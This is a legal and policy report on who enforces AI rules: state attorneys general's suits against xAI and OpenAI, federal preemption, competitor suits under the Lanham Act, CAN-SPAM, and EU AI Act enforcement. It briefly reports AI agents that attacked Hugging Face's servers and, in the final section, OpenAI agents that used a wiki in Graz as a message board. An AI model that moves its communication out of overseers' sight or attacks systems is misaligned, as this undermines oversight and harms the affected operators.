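Because a case can take years, the company usually asks for a preliminary injunction to block the law in the meantime. It must show that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. The judge also weighs the harm to the state and the public. A company that challenges a whole law on free speech grounds has a harder task, because under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the law's unconstitutional uses must substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

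This strategy works best against laws that an attorney general enforces, since the company needs an official to sue. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to let abortion clinics sue Texas's attorney general over a ban that the state left to private people to enforce. An employer worried about Illinois's biometric law (BIPA) has the same problem and would normally have to wait until a worker sued to raise its constitutional objections.

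### California's training data law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013, the law requiring summaries of training data, took effect. Bonta argued that xAI lacked standing. Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed, according to PPC Land (2026), because xAI had published only a limited summary and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. California's Justice Department has in fact requested money to monitor and enforce the requirement, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

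xAI's property claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property, and xAI argued that a fuller summary would tell rivals what data to collect. On March 4, 2026, Bernal refused to block the law. He found that xAI had written mostly about what AI companies in general might do, without alleging that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty. xAI has a better argument about older models, because the law reaches back to 2022 and a developer could not have known then that it would have to disclose anything.

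The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. xAI wanted Bernal to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to have a compelling reason for the law and to tailor it narrowly to that reason. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help customers compare products, and applied a less demanding test. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win. An injunction requires a probable win, so the law stayed in force, but Bernal did not rule that it was constitutional.

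A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. In 2024, the same court ruled for X Corp., another Musk company, finding that it would probably defeat a California law requiring reports from social media companies, according to Law360's *9th Circuit Reverses Injunction Denial In X Corp's Bid* (2024). Those reports had to explain how a company defined contested categories such as hate speech. The list of data sources at issue in xAI's case is more factual, which helps California.

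A broad ruling for xAI could weaken the frontier safety laws, which also require companies to publish information. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, which addresses much of the property claim but not the objection to compelled speech. If courts accepted that objection, an AG could still sue a developer for a false statement about safety, but might be unable to force a developer to publish anything.

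### Minnesota's ban on fake nude images

Minnesota forbids companies to let users generate realistic nude images of identifiable people. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. The legislature passed the ban in May 2026 with one dissenting vote. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines.

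A federal judge twice refused to block Minnesota's nudification ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the judge's view that a company facing irreparable harm would have acted sooner. But on October 2 an appeals court halted enforcement while it considers xAI's appeal. *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the order as a single sentence without reasons, so it is hard to tell what the appeals judges thought of the ban or the delay. In February the same court had refused to block Minnesota's law on political deepfakes because the challenger had waited 16 months.

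An order against an attorney general does not automatically bind private plaintiffs. If the Minnesota order covers only the attorney general, victims could still try to sue, and xAI would have to defend itself against each lawsuit.

### Did the lawsuit end Colorado's 2024 act?

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent their software from discriminating, even unintentionally, in important decisions. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the act was due to take effect. On April 24 the federal Justice Department joined the case, which PPC Land (2026) describes as the first time the federal government had challenged a state AI law in court.

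The department's complaint relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and alleged that the act both compelled and authorized discrimination, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). On this view, a company that must avoid unequal results will treat people differently by race or sex to make the results equal. The act also exempted efforts to increase diversity, so the state would be permitting some kinds of discrimination while forbidding others.

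Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case instead of defending the act, and a magistrate judge approved the arrangement on April 27. *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that it protected companies from investigation and penalties for anything they did up to two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Because only the AG could enforce the act, his agreement was enough to suspend it. If individuals had been able to sue, he could not have given up their claims.

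Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement law on May 14, five weeks after xAI sued. It mainly requires companies to give people notices and explanations, and the attorney general is still the only one who can enforce it. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that legislators had removed many safety and testing requirements.

The timing suggests that the lawsuit mattered, but the state had been trying to rewrite the act long before. Polis and Weiser had expressed reservations about the act, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Legislators had postponed it to allow time for changes, and in March a working group set up by the governor delivered a new draft. But in late April nobody had introduced a bill based on that draft, StateScoop (2026) reported, and the session was due to end in mid-May.

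That deadline explains the rush at least as well as the lawsuit does. The April 27 order reduced the pressure, because companies no longer faced penalties from June 30 if legislators failed to agree. The suit probably strengthened those who wanted a weaker law and may have helped break the deadlock, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. Because no court ruled on the 2024 act, other states can learn little from the case about which AI laws are constitutional.

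### What the executive order can and cannot do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It told the U.S. attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with AI laws the administration considers "onerous" would also lose access to the money in a $42 billion federal broadband program that isn't needed to build networks. The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to identify those laws, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

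An executive order directs the federal government's own staff. It cannot repeal a state law or stop an AG from suing under one. Under the constitutional rule called preemption, state law gives way to the Constitution, treaties and valid federal law. A president can ask Congress to pass a federal AI law or ask a judge to strike down a state one, but cannot pass or strike down a law alone. The funding threat also depends on Congress, which controls federal spending. A state that lost money could argue that Congress never authorized the condition.

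The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026 to challenge state laws that, in its view, unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with federal rules or are otherwise unlawful. The Supreme Court weakened the commerce argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork came from other states. A state could make a similar defense of an AI law that treats local and outside companies alike, although a judge could still find that the law's burdens on trade clearly exceed its benefits. The conflict argument requires a federal rule that conflicts with the state law, and Congress has passed no general AI safety statute.

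In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to fill that gap by proposing a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 act would be invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An agency can sometimes preempt state law through a formal rule that Congress authorized, so EPIC's reply that the FTC has no power to do so is too sweeping. But a policy statement is only the agency's opinion, and judges do not have to accept it.

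### What Congress is considering

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a narrower proposal. Their draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours.

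The same two members sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers, but only in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Those are the main subjects of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. If the bar also covered existing laws, the attorneys general of those states would lose most of what the laws let them enforce.

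In November Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one. If Congress required developers to report a serious incident within seven days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one. The comparison would be harder if a state required more audits than Congress but accepted less thorough ones, and a court might have to decide which rule was more protective.

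Bills that do not pass by early January 2027 expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them in the new Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says this could lead to a federal standard. Trump could veto a bill that he thought left the states too much power, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Which lawsuits would survive?

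The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. Most current lawsuits fall within those exceptions.

| Basis for a lawsuit | Example | Probable result under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety law | California's SB 53 | Loses most of its duties, unless Congress adopts a floor |
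| General consumer protection (UDAP) law | The states' suits over ChatGPT | Survives |
| Public nuisance | California's suit over the Hugging Face attack | Survives, but orders about model testing are open to challenge |
| Product liability and negligence | The families' suits against OpenAI | Survives |
| Privacy law | Illinois's BIPA | Survives |
| Companion chatbot law | California's SB 243 | Protections for minors survive; other duties probably do too |

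Courts can still block some state claims even when a federal law makes an exception for general laws. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the federal law deregulating airlines prevented AGs from using their consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a product liability claim over a car without an airbag, even though the federal safety act preserved ordinary liability claims, because the claim would have interfered with a federal plan that let carmakers choose among several safety devices. If Congress let AI developers choose their own safety tests, OpenAI could argue that a state court may not require a particular one.

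By that reasoning, deception claims are less likely to be preempted than demands about how a company builds or tests its models, because penalizing a false advertisement adds no new safety duty. Texas's request that an outside evaluator approve each new OpenAI model before release looks much more like the audits the bill would reserve for federal law. California's Unfair Competition Law would survive as a general law, but nobody could use it to enforce an SB 53 duty that Congress had displaced.

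### One national rule or many enforcers?

The federal government's main argument for a national standard is that 50 sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups. Developers usually sell the same model nationwide, so the strictest large state can in effect decide how it is built for people in other states, who cannot vote there. The argument about start-ups is weaker for the frontier safety laws, which penalize only large developers, than for AB 2013, which has no size threshold. A ban on AI-specific state laws would not spare companies from suits in many courts, since OpenAI already faces eleven states under general laws.

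Attorneys general of both parties have opposed preemption. In November 2025, 36 of them urged Congress not to stop states from regulating AI, citing scams, explicit deepfakes and chatbots that harm children. Part of their case is that states act faster, having passed and enforced rules while Congress has debated. Another part is accountability. Defending the state's ban on fake nude images, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) argued that the public suffers when a court blocks laws made by representatives whom voters can remove.

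The case for uniform rules is strongest for frontier models, whose dangers cross state borders, but uniform rules do not require a single federal enforcer. Congress could set one standard and let every state attorney general sue over violations, as it did for unwanted calls. Developers would then have one set of duties, and states could still sue if a federal agency declined to act.

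## When do competitors sue in the United States?

Companies in the United States sue their rivals when they expect a suit to protect their sales, trade secrets or access to customers. A more careful competitor may sue over a false safety claim that takes business from it. The main law for such suits is the Lanham Act of 1946, a federal trademark statute that also lets businesses, but not consumers, sue over false advertising. Few competitors' suits under the act concern safety, and AI companies' best-known suits against each other rest on other laws.

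### Who can sue over a false advertisement

A plaintiff under the Lanham Act must prove that the defendant made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising. She must also show that the statement could deceive a substantial part of its audience, was likely to influence their purchases, and injured or will probably injure her business.

The Supreme Court defined the injury a plaintiff needs in order to sue in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014). Lexmark sold some toner cartridges with a microchip that disabled them once they were empty, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Lexmark Int'l, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc*. Static Control made a substitute chip for companies that refilled the cartridges. It alleged that Lexmark had falsely told those companies that using the substitute chip was illegal. Static Control did not sell cartridges itself,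 so Lexmark argued that it was not a competitor and could not sue.

Justice Antonin Scalia (2014), writing for a unanimous Court, let the claim proceed. The plaintiff needs an injury to "a commercial interest in sales or business reputation" (quoted in Tushnet, 2014, *We all stand*), and the false statement must be the proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of that injury. A direct competitor usually meets this test, but a supplier can too. If an AI developer falsely advertised that an outside testing company had approved its model, the testing company could sue over the damage to its reputation, but a hospital that bought the model could not, because it would be injured as a customer.

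A second case from 2014 concerned whether a company can sue over statements that a public agency also regulates. Coca-Cola sold a juice blend whose label prominently displayed "pomegranate" and "blueberry". According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola Co* (2014), the blend contained 0.3 percent pomegranate juice and 0.2 percent blueberry juice. POM Wonderful, which sold a competing blend, said it lost sales because of the label. The lower courts ruled against POM because federal food law, which only the government can enforce, already covered the label.

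The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts 8–0. McDermott's *POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola Co* summarizes Justice Anthony Kennedy's reasoning that the Lanham Act and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act complement each other, and that Congress did not block private suits under the first by leaving enforcement of the second to the government. If Congress passed an AI safety law that only a federal agency could enforce, the same reasoning would probably still let a developer sue a rival under the Lanham Act over false safety claims. The argument would be weaker if the agency had approved the wording in advance, which the Food and Drug Administration does not do for juice labels.

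POM had won only the right to a trial. In 2016 a jury found that the label was not misleading.

### Suing over safety tests that never took place

Suppose an AI developer, Alder, advertises to hospitals that its medical model "passed 200 safety tests", although Alder never ran any. Birch, a competitor that did test its own model, loses ten contracts to Alder and sues.

Birch needs a statement that a court can find true or false. If Alder had merely called its model "the safest AI for hospitals", a judge would probably have treated the phrase as puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. The statement also has to appear in advertising. A brochure sent to hundreds of hospitals qualifies, but a safety framework required by California's SB 53 might not, because Alder could argue that it published the framework to obey the law and not to attract customers.

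Next, Birch has to prove that the statement is false. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for advertising a claim without evidence. Petty's *Supplanting Government Regulation with Competitor Lawsuits*, a 1991 comparison of the two systems, says that a Lanham Act plaintiff usually cannot win on lack of evidence alone. Advertisements that promise evidence are an exception, because the plaintiff can show that the evidence does not exist. Alder's advertisement fits the exception, so Birch does not have to prove that the model is dangerous.

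Small changes in the wording would make the case much harder.

| What Alder advertises | What is true | Birch's chances |
|---|---|---|
| "Passed 200 safety tests" | Alder ran no tests | Good, because the promised evidence does not exist |
| "Never gives dangerous advice" | Alder ran no tests | Uncertain, because Birch must show that the model gives dangerous advice |
| "Tested by doctors" | Doctors tested an older version | Uncertain, because Birch must show that the claim misled buyers |
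| "The safest AI for hospitals" | Alder ran no tests | Poor, because the claim is too vague |
| Nothing about safety | Alder ran no tests | Poor, because the act does not generally punish silence |

Petty illustrates the second row with Aspercreme, an arthritis cream. The FTC could challenge its maker for lacking proof that the cream worked, but a competitor would have needed expensive tests to prove that it did not. An AI developer can test a rival's product more easily. Birch can buy access to Alder's model, ask it thousands of questions and have its own specialists assess the answers. Birch would have more trouble showing that Alder never ran the tests, because Alder has the evidence. Birch needs some factual basis for the accusation before it sues, perhaps from a former employee, and can demand Alder's records only once the case is under way.

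Companies can also sue over exaggerated attacks on their products. *Trademark Law* (Beebe, 2019) reproduces a ruling on Clorox commercials in which a goldfish watched water drip out of a Ziploc bag at about one drop every one to two seconds. Ziploc's maker, S.C. Johnson, tested the bags and found that more than a third did not leak at all and most of the others leaked much more slowly. The court banned the commercials. An AI company that published a chart exaggerating how often a rival's model failed safety tests would face a similar risk.

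If an advertisement is plainly false, courts generally presume that it deceives people. If it is literally true but misleading, as in the third row, the plaintiff normally needs a survey of buyers. Petty found that judges begin to take such a survey seriously when about 15 percent of the audience draws the wrong conclusion. Birch must also show that the claim was material, meaning likely to affect a purchase. That is easy if hospitals ask every supplier for test results, but much harder if Alder makes the same claim to people who use a free chatbot to plan their holidays.

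Birch's hardest task is proving how much money it lost, because Alder can point to many other explanations for the lost contracts. A corporate lawyer quoted in *Litigating Damages Claims In Lanham Act False Advertising* (Tushnet, 2015) lists competing product launches, quality problems and cuts in the plaintiff's own advertising. Alder could add that its model was cheaper, or that the hospitals would otherwise have chosen one of four other suppliers.

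Suppose Birch would have earned $400,000 from each of the ten contracts, or $4 million in total, and the lawsuit costs $2 million. Birch has an 80 percent chance of proving that the advertisement was false but, if it does, only a 25 percent chance of proving that the advertisement caused the losses. The expected damages are therefore $800,000, and Birch would not sue for them alone. To get an injunction, it only has to show that it is likely to suffer harm. Congress made this easier in 2020 by telling judges to presume irreparable harm once the plaintiff has proved a violation. If an injunction would bring Birch $3 million in future business, an 80 percent chance of getting one is worth another $2.4 million, which raises the expected value of the suit to $3.2 million and makes it worth bringing.

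A court would probably order Alder to stop claiming that its model passed the tests. Alder could obey by deleting one sentence and go on selling the untested model. Petty cites a case in which a company launched a revised campaign within days of an injunction. Birch would get what it wanted if hospitals stopped preferring Alder, but no one would have tested the model.

Judges have occasionally gone further. In *Ciba-Geigy v. Thompson Medical* (1985), a court halted sales of an appetite suppressant until clinical studies supported the claim that it worked for 17 hours. The order also covered the plaintiff's own product, which was claimed to last 15 hours. An equivalent order against Alder would keep the model off the market until it passed the tests, but a developer that isn't sure of its own safety claims has good reason not to start such a case. *Private Remedies for False or Misleading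 Advertising* also mentions the "unclean hands" defense, which could defeat the developer's suit if it has behaved just as badly.

### Who wins, and what they get

Petty examined 126 false advertising cases with reported decisions through mid-1989, along with 138 FTC advertising cases from 1978 to 1988. By his count, competitors won about 65 percent of their cases, and the FTC won nearly all of its own.

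| | Competitors' suits | FTC cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 126 | 138 |
| Success rate | About 65 percent | Nearly 100 percent |
| Cases about safety | 2 | 21 |
| Safety cases as a share of the total | 1.6 percent | 15 percent |

The 65 percent is generous because it includes 26 cases in which the competitor had only survived a motion to dismiss. Petty assumed that the defendants in those cases stopped the advertising and settled. Fifty-two plaintiffs, or 41 percent, had won an injunction, and five had won money. The FTC's record also looks better than it is, since most of its victories were settlements and an agency can choose cases it is almost sure to win.

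The difference in safety cases matters more for AI. Petty's explanation is that judges in Lanham Act cases don't explicitly consider physical injury to consumers. But a competitor can have a commercial reason to sue over safety, as the toymaker Playskool did in one of the two competitor suits. Another company advertised a toy as compatible with Playskool's, but the two could not be connected safely, and parents might have blamed Playskool for an accident. The court stopped the sale of the other company's toy. An AI developer might similarly sue a company that sold an unsafe add-on for its model.

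Petty also estimated that consumers could benefit from slightly less than half of the competitors' suits, compared with about 90 percent of the FTC's cases. Competitors more often sued over claims that buyers could easily check, or over cheap products that a disappointed customer would not buy again. By that standard, a lawsuit over a claim about safety tests could benefit customers, because they cannot practically check the claim.

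These figures are more than 35 years old and leave out suits that ended without a reported decision. Newer statistics usually combine false advertising with trademark disputes. LexisNexis' *Lex Machina Releases 2021 Copyright and Trademark Litigation Report*, for example, states that 56 percent of trademark cases ended in a settlement and that courts awarded $4.9 billion in statutory damages under the Lanham Act over three years against defendants who never responded. None of the $4.9 billion was for false advertising, because the act allows statutory damages only against counterfeiters and people who register misleading internet domains.

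Competitors sometimes win large amounts. In 2022 a jury awarded the drinks company Monster Energy $293 million, mostly for false advertising, in its suit against the maker of Bang, an energy drink advertised as containing "Super Creatine". Bang's maker filed for bankruptcy within weeks. Monster bought the business the following year and kept the drink on sale without the claim.

Courts still disagree about when a false advertiser must hand over its profits. Several scholars and the group Truth in Advertising asked the Supreme Court in February 2026 to clarify whether plaintiffs must prove intent, according to Tushnet, who signed the brief. In July a federal appeals court ruled that an executive liable for false advertising did not have to give up his salary. If other courts follow that decision, the head of an AI company who approved a false safety claim would personally risk less than the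 company.

### The advertising industry's own tribunal

Companies can also complain to the National Advertising Division (NAD), which the advertising industry set up in 1971. Its lawyers review national advertising and recommend that companies change or drop unsupported claims. Both sides submit their evidence in writing, without the depositions and document demands that make a lawsuit expensive. A simple case can take about a month. The advertiser can appeal to a panel of the National Advertising Review Board.

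Birch would have an easier case before the NAD than in court, because the advertiser has to show it had a reasonable basis for its claim. Alder would have to produce its 200 tests. The same rule would apply to the claim that its model "never gives dangerous advice", so Birch would not need to prove that the advice was dangerous. But the NAD cannot award damages, and its decisions are not binding. Most companies follow them anyway. If one refuses, the NAD can refer the case to the FTC.

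That threat is weaker when the FTC has little interest in acting. Petty quotes a 1983 complaint that the industry's reviewers had found nearly 60 unsupported claims by national advertisers in a year when the FTC had not acted against any major national campaign.

In 2025, the NAD ruled on claims that Apple and Microsoft had made about their AI products. Apple had advertised its Apple Intelligence features as "available now", although it released some of them months after the iPhone 16 and had not yet released an improved version of its assistant Siri. The NAD recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Microsoft had advertised that up to 75 percent of users said its Copilot assistant made them more productive. The NAD found that the underlying study measured how productive people felt, not how much they produced, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis. Both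 companies disagreed with parts of the decisions but agreed to follow them.

The Microsoft decision would be useful in a dispute about safety, because by the same reasoning a survey in which hospital staff said they trusted a model would not support a claim that the model was safe. But neither case concerned safety, and both came from the NAD's own monitoring of advertisements, not from a competitor's complaint.

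### Spam, a law that only businesses can enforce privately

Congress restricted private suits even more tightly in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. The act forbids commercial emails with false sender information or misleading subject lines and requires them to offer a way to unsubscribe. The FTC and state attorneys general do most of the enforcement. Hogan Lovells' *Ninth Circuit Rules on CAN-SPAM Standing Requirements* explains that the only private party that can sue is a "provider of Internet access service adversely affected by a violation". This excludes individuals who receive spam. A provider can seek an injunction and the greater of its actual losses or statutory damages.

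James Gordon tried to qualify as a provider. He ran a small website that provided email addresses for himself, friends and relatives, and he signed those addresses up for 100 to 150 mailing lists. He then sued many of the senders, including the marketing company Virtumundo.

In *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009), a federal appeals court held that Gordon was neither a genuine provider nor adversely affected. The judges noted that Congress had wanted to limit private suits to a small group, and warned that the "siren song of substantial statutory damages" would attract opportunists, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Deals Blow to "Professional" CAN-SPAM Complaint Mills* (2009). A provider must suffer the kind of harm internet companies do, such as the cost of extra equipment or staff, not just the annoyance of deleting messages.

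The decision stopped a man who had created his own injury, much as another court stopped the woman who bought 35 phones to collect unwanted calls. But the judges declined to say exactly who counts as a provider, and Goldman criticized them for this in *An End to Spam Litigation Factories* (2009). That uncertainty also affects ordinary businesses. Melaleuca, which gave its employees email addresses, lost a later suit partly because it paid an outside firm to run the email system (CircleID, *Yet Another Unfortunate CAN SPAM Case*, 2010). The firm transferred its claims to Melaleuca, but only after Melaleuca had sued.

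Large internet companies did use the law. In 2009 Facebook won $711 million from Sanford Wallace, who had sent spam through its users' accounts, and an order banning him from the site. It did not expect to collect most of the money. A company of Facebook's size can afford to trace a spammer and sue for an order alone, but few recipients can. Wallace later went to prison only because federal prosecutors also charged him. Spam still accounts for almost half of all email, and filters do more than lawsuits to keep it out of most inboxes.

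Gordon had also sued under Washington State's anti-spam law, which let recipients sue. The appeals court ruled that CAN-SPAM preempted that claim, as Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Limits Standing Under CAN-SPAM Act, Preempts Washington Anti-Spam Statute* (2009) reports. So Congress gave recipients no federal right to sue and took away part of the right their state had given them. But it left states free to ban false or deceptive emails. In 2025 Washington's highest court ruled that the state law bans any false information in a subject line, such as a claim that a sale ends today when it does not. Recipients have since sued many retailers.

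A federal AI law modeled on CAN-SPAM might let a platform like Hugging Face sue a developer whose agents attacked its servers, but not let the platform's users sue over their exposed data. The platform could enforce the law well because it can trace the attack and calculate the cost of repairs. But it would have no reason to sue over harms that don't cost it money, such as a chatbot's effect on a suicidal teenager.

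### What AI companies have sued each other over

The four most prominent recent suits between AI rivals concern trade secrets, competition and OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. Elon Musk or his companies brought three of them.

| Suit | Main accusation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | OpenAI abandoned its founding mission | A jury rejected the suit in May |
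| *xAI v. OpenAI* | OpenAI took secrets by hiring xAI's engineers | A judge dismissed it in June, and xAI is appealing |
| *X Corp. v. Apple and OpenAI* | Apple and OpenAI shut out rival chatbots | Apple has settled, and OpenAI faces trial in March 2027 |
| *Apple v. OpenAI* | OpenAI took Apple's trade secrets | Undecided |

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he later accused the company of betraying its promise to benefit humanity and sought $150 billion. Of the four suits, this one was the most closely related to safety, because people worried about AI had valued OpenAI's nonprofit mission as a restraint on commercial pressure. But a victory for Musk would also have weakened OpenAI as the main competitor of his own company, xAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware,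 who do not compete with OpenAI, had already obtained safety conditions when it restructured in 2025.

In the trade secrets case, xAI alleged that OpenAI had hired its engineers and encouraged them to bring confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI revise it, then dismissed it for good on June 15. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former engineer, Xuechen Li, to take trade secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). In July, OpenAI asked her to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, arguing that the suit should never have been filed (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026).

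X Corp. and xAI filed their antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, after Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. They sought billions of dollars. Apple and OpenAI replied that their agreement was never exclusive. In September 2026 Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple without disclosing what they had received in return (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). The judge refused to let OpenAI see the terms, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. A jury in Fort Worth will hear the remaining claims in March, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters.

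A company sued by a competitor can respond with its own accusations within months. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, and by October OpenAI was alleging that a former OpenAI employee had taken files about an unreleased product to Apple. OpenAI also asked for time to consider counterclaims (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

No plaintiff in the four suits asks a court to make a company test a model or fix a dangerous one, so none of the suits directly concerns safety. Four cases, three of them from one feud, are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with Petty's finding of two safety cases out of 126. All four rely on older laws. The frontier safety laws don't give competitors their own right to sue, so competitors are left with indirect routes such as California's Unfair Competition Law.

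Trade secret suits offer larger rewards than most false advertising suits. Between 2023 and 2025, juries awarded more than $1.2 billion in these cases, including $510 million in punitive damages, according to Lex Machina, and federal filings reached a record in 2025. But the cases that went to trial took a median of 1,124 days (about three years). By then an AI developer would probably have replaced the disputed model several times. A competitor worried about a rival's current model would need a preliminary injunction within weeks.

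Trade secret law can also discourage suits over safety. In the imaginary case of Alder and Birch, the best witness would be an engineer who left Alder for Birch and knew that the tests had never taken place. If she brought Alder's internal files with her, Alder could sue both her and Birch. Judge Lin's ruling that passively receiving information is not theft of a trade secret gives Birch some protection, but Birch would lose it if it asked for the files. Federal law lets the engineer give the files in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, so it would be safer for her to take them to an attorney general than to Birch.

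## Who can enforce AI rules in Europe?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, relies on public authorities. National regulators enforce most of its rules on AI products, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Anyone can complain to these authorities, but the Act gives individuals no right to sue. Private parties can still sue in some cases. German companies can sue competitors for breaking certain laws, and in 2025 a Spanish court ordered Meta to pay €479 million to media companies for gaining an advantage by breaking data protection law. Consumer associations can sue over breaches of the AI Act, and a new product liability law covers defective software sold from December 9, 2026.

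### The authorities and their powers

The Act treats a model and a product built on it separately. If a start-up sells a scheduling assistant that runs on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the assistant. The AI Office supervises both ChatGPT and its underlying model, because OpenAI makes both. The Office also covers AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents complicate this division and could delay a response. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the fault may lie in the model or in the software around it, and each may have a different supervisor.

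Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from model developers, test their models and order them to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model in the EU or have it recalled. Before giving such an order, it normally holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, and the Commission can make those commitments binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

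The maximum fine for a model developer is €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, whereas California's frontier safety law allows at most $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers to its questions. The maximum is €35 million or 7 percent of turnover for practices that the Act bans, such as harmful manipulation.

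Many of the Act's strictest duties do not apply yet, so no authority or rival can enforce them. These duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans. In 2026 legislators postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts.

### What the authorities had done by late 2026

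Member states were supposed to appoint their authorities by August 2, 2025. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risks, found that by June 17 nine countries had appointed both authorities the Act requires, twelve had made some progress, and six, including Austria and Belgium, had appointed neither.

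Germany caught up in the summer. ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reports that the German parliament passed the necessary law in June. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), which already regulated telephone and energy networks, announced on July 29 that it was starting work immediately.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions to model developers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The questions went to more than 30 companies, most of which were not already in informal contact with the Office. On September 11, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case.

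One of those incidents could test the Act's requirement that developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI's agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this publicly on September 5 and filed an incident report with the Commission. Cornelißen cites a press report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Regnier would not say when the Commission received OpenAI's report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was late.

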